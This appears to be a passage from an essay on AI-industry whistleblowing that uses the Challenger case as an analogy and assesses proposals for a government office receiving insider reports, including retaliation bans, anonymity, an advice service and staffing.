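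The dispute before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster resembles those inside AI companies more than most fraud cases do. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned in a July 1985 memo that rubber seals in the boosters might fail. The night before the launch, he and several colleagues argued that the weather was too cold to fly. Their data were incomplete, and managers overruled them. The seals failed, and seven astronauts died.

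Everyone involved had heard the warning, so neither a hotline nor a reward for reporting violations would have helped. Hindsight also distorts the evidence from this case. People remember Boisjoly because he was right, but nobody keeps a list of engineers who objected to launches that then went well. A company can't delay every launch that somebody objects to, because it would soon be unable to launch at all.

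Findings about fear and retaliation should apply better to AI safety concerns, since a manager can punish an engineer for a safety warning as easily as for exposing a fraud. Findings that employees tend to report internally first should also apply better. Findings on rewards apply only where a law sets a clear duty, such as SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. For disputed dangers, researchers could measure whether a qualified person answered, how long it took, and whether the decision-makers saw the concern before they decided, all without knowing whether the concern was justified.

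### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's ten recommendations describe an office that would receive and investigate tips from the whole industry. It would pay whistleblowers a large percentage of penalties, and the penalties would have to exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. The law would ban retaliation, and the government would offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and the office would protect their identities from hackers. It would need enough staff and money, and a body to advise people who are thinking of reporting. It would also need publicity and training so that people know about it, and public endorsements so that they trust it.

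The support for these ideas is uneven. The ban on retaliation follows most directly from the 30 cases. The case for witness protection rests on four people who received death threats, including a United Nations official who had spoken out about Sudan. Anonymity is sensible, but few people in the sample wanted it, which Beri and Baker attribute to stress and to their own choice of famous cases. They also suggest special visas for whistleblowers abroad, but these might do more good inside the United States, where a foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa generally has at most 60 days to find a new employer after a dismissal.

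The advice body is tenth on the list but deserves more attention. If half of insiders can't tell whether a concern is serious, some will report trivial problems and others will fail to report serious ones. AIWI's Third Opinion service already lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without naming their employer or revealing confidential information. A public office could offer a similar service with experts who are allowed to see confidential information, and could also tell insiders whether the law would protect them.

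The office should be easier to staff than the SEC's, where critics say 30 to 50 people sift tens of thousands of tips a year. Few people work at the leading AI developers, so insiders would probably send hundreds of reports at most. The public could send far more, many of them written by chatbots. The office could give insiders a separate queue, and a lawyer could confirm where an anonymous reporter works without revealing her name. The office would also need the power to demand a written answer from a developer about a danger that breaks no law. Without that power, it would have to close many of the most important cases without investigating them.

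The office should not also collect reports of honest mistakes. It has to help punish companies in order to pay rewards, and the FAA learned in 1975 that people don't report their own mistakes to an agency that punishes. An engineer who accidentally gave an agent access to the internet needs to be able to report it to a body that cannot fine her employer or tell her manager who she is. If she discovers that an executive has hidden the incident from regulators, she needs an office that can investigate him.
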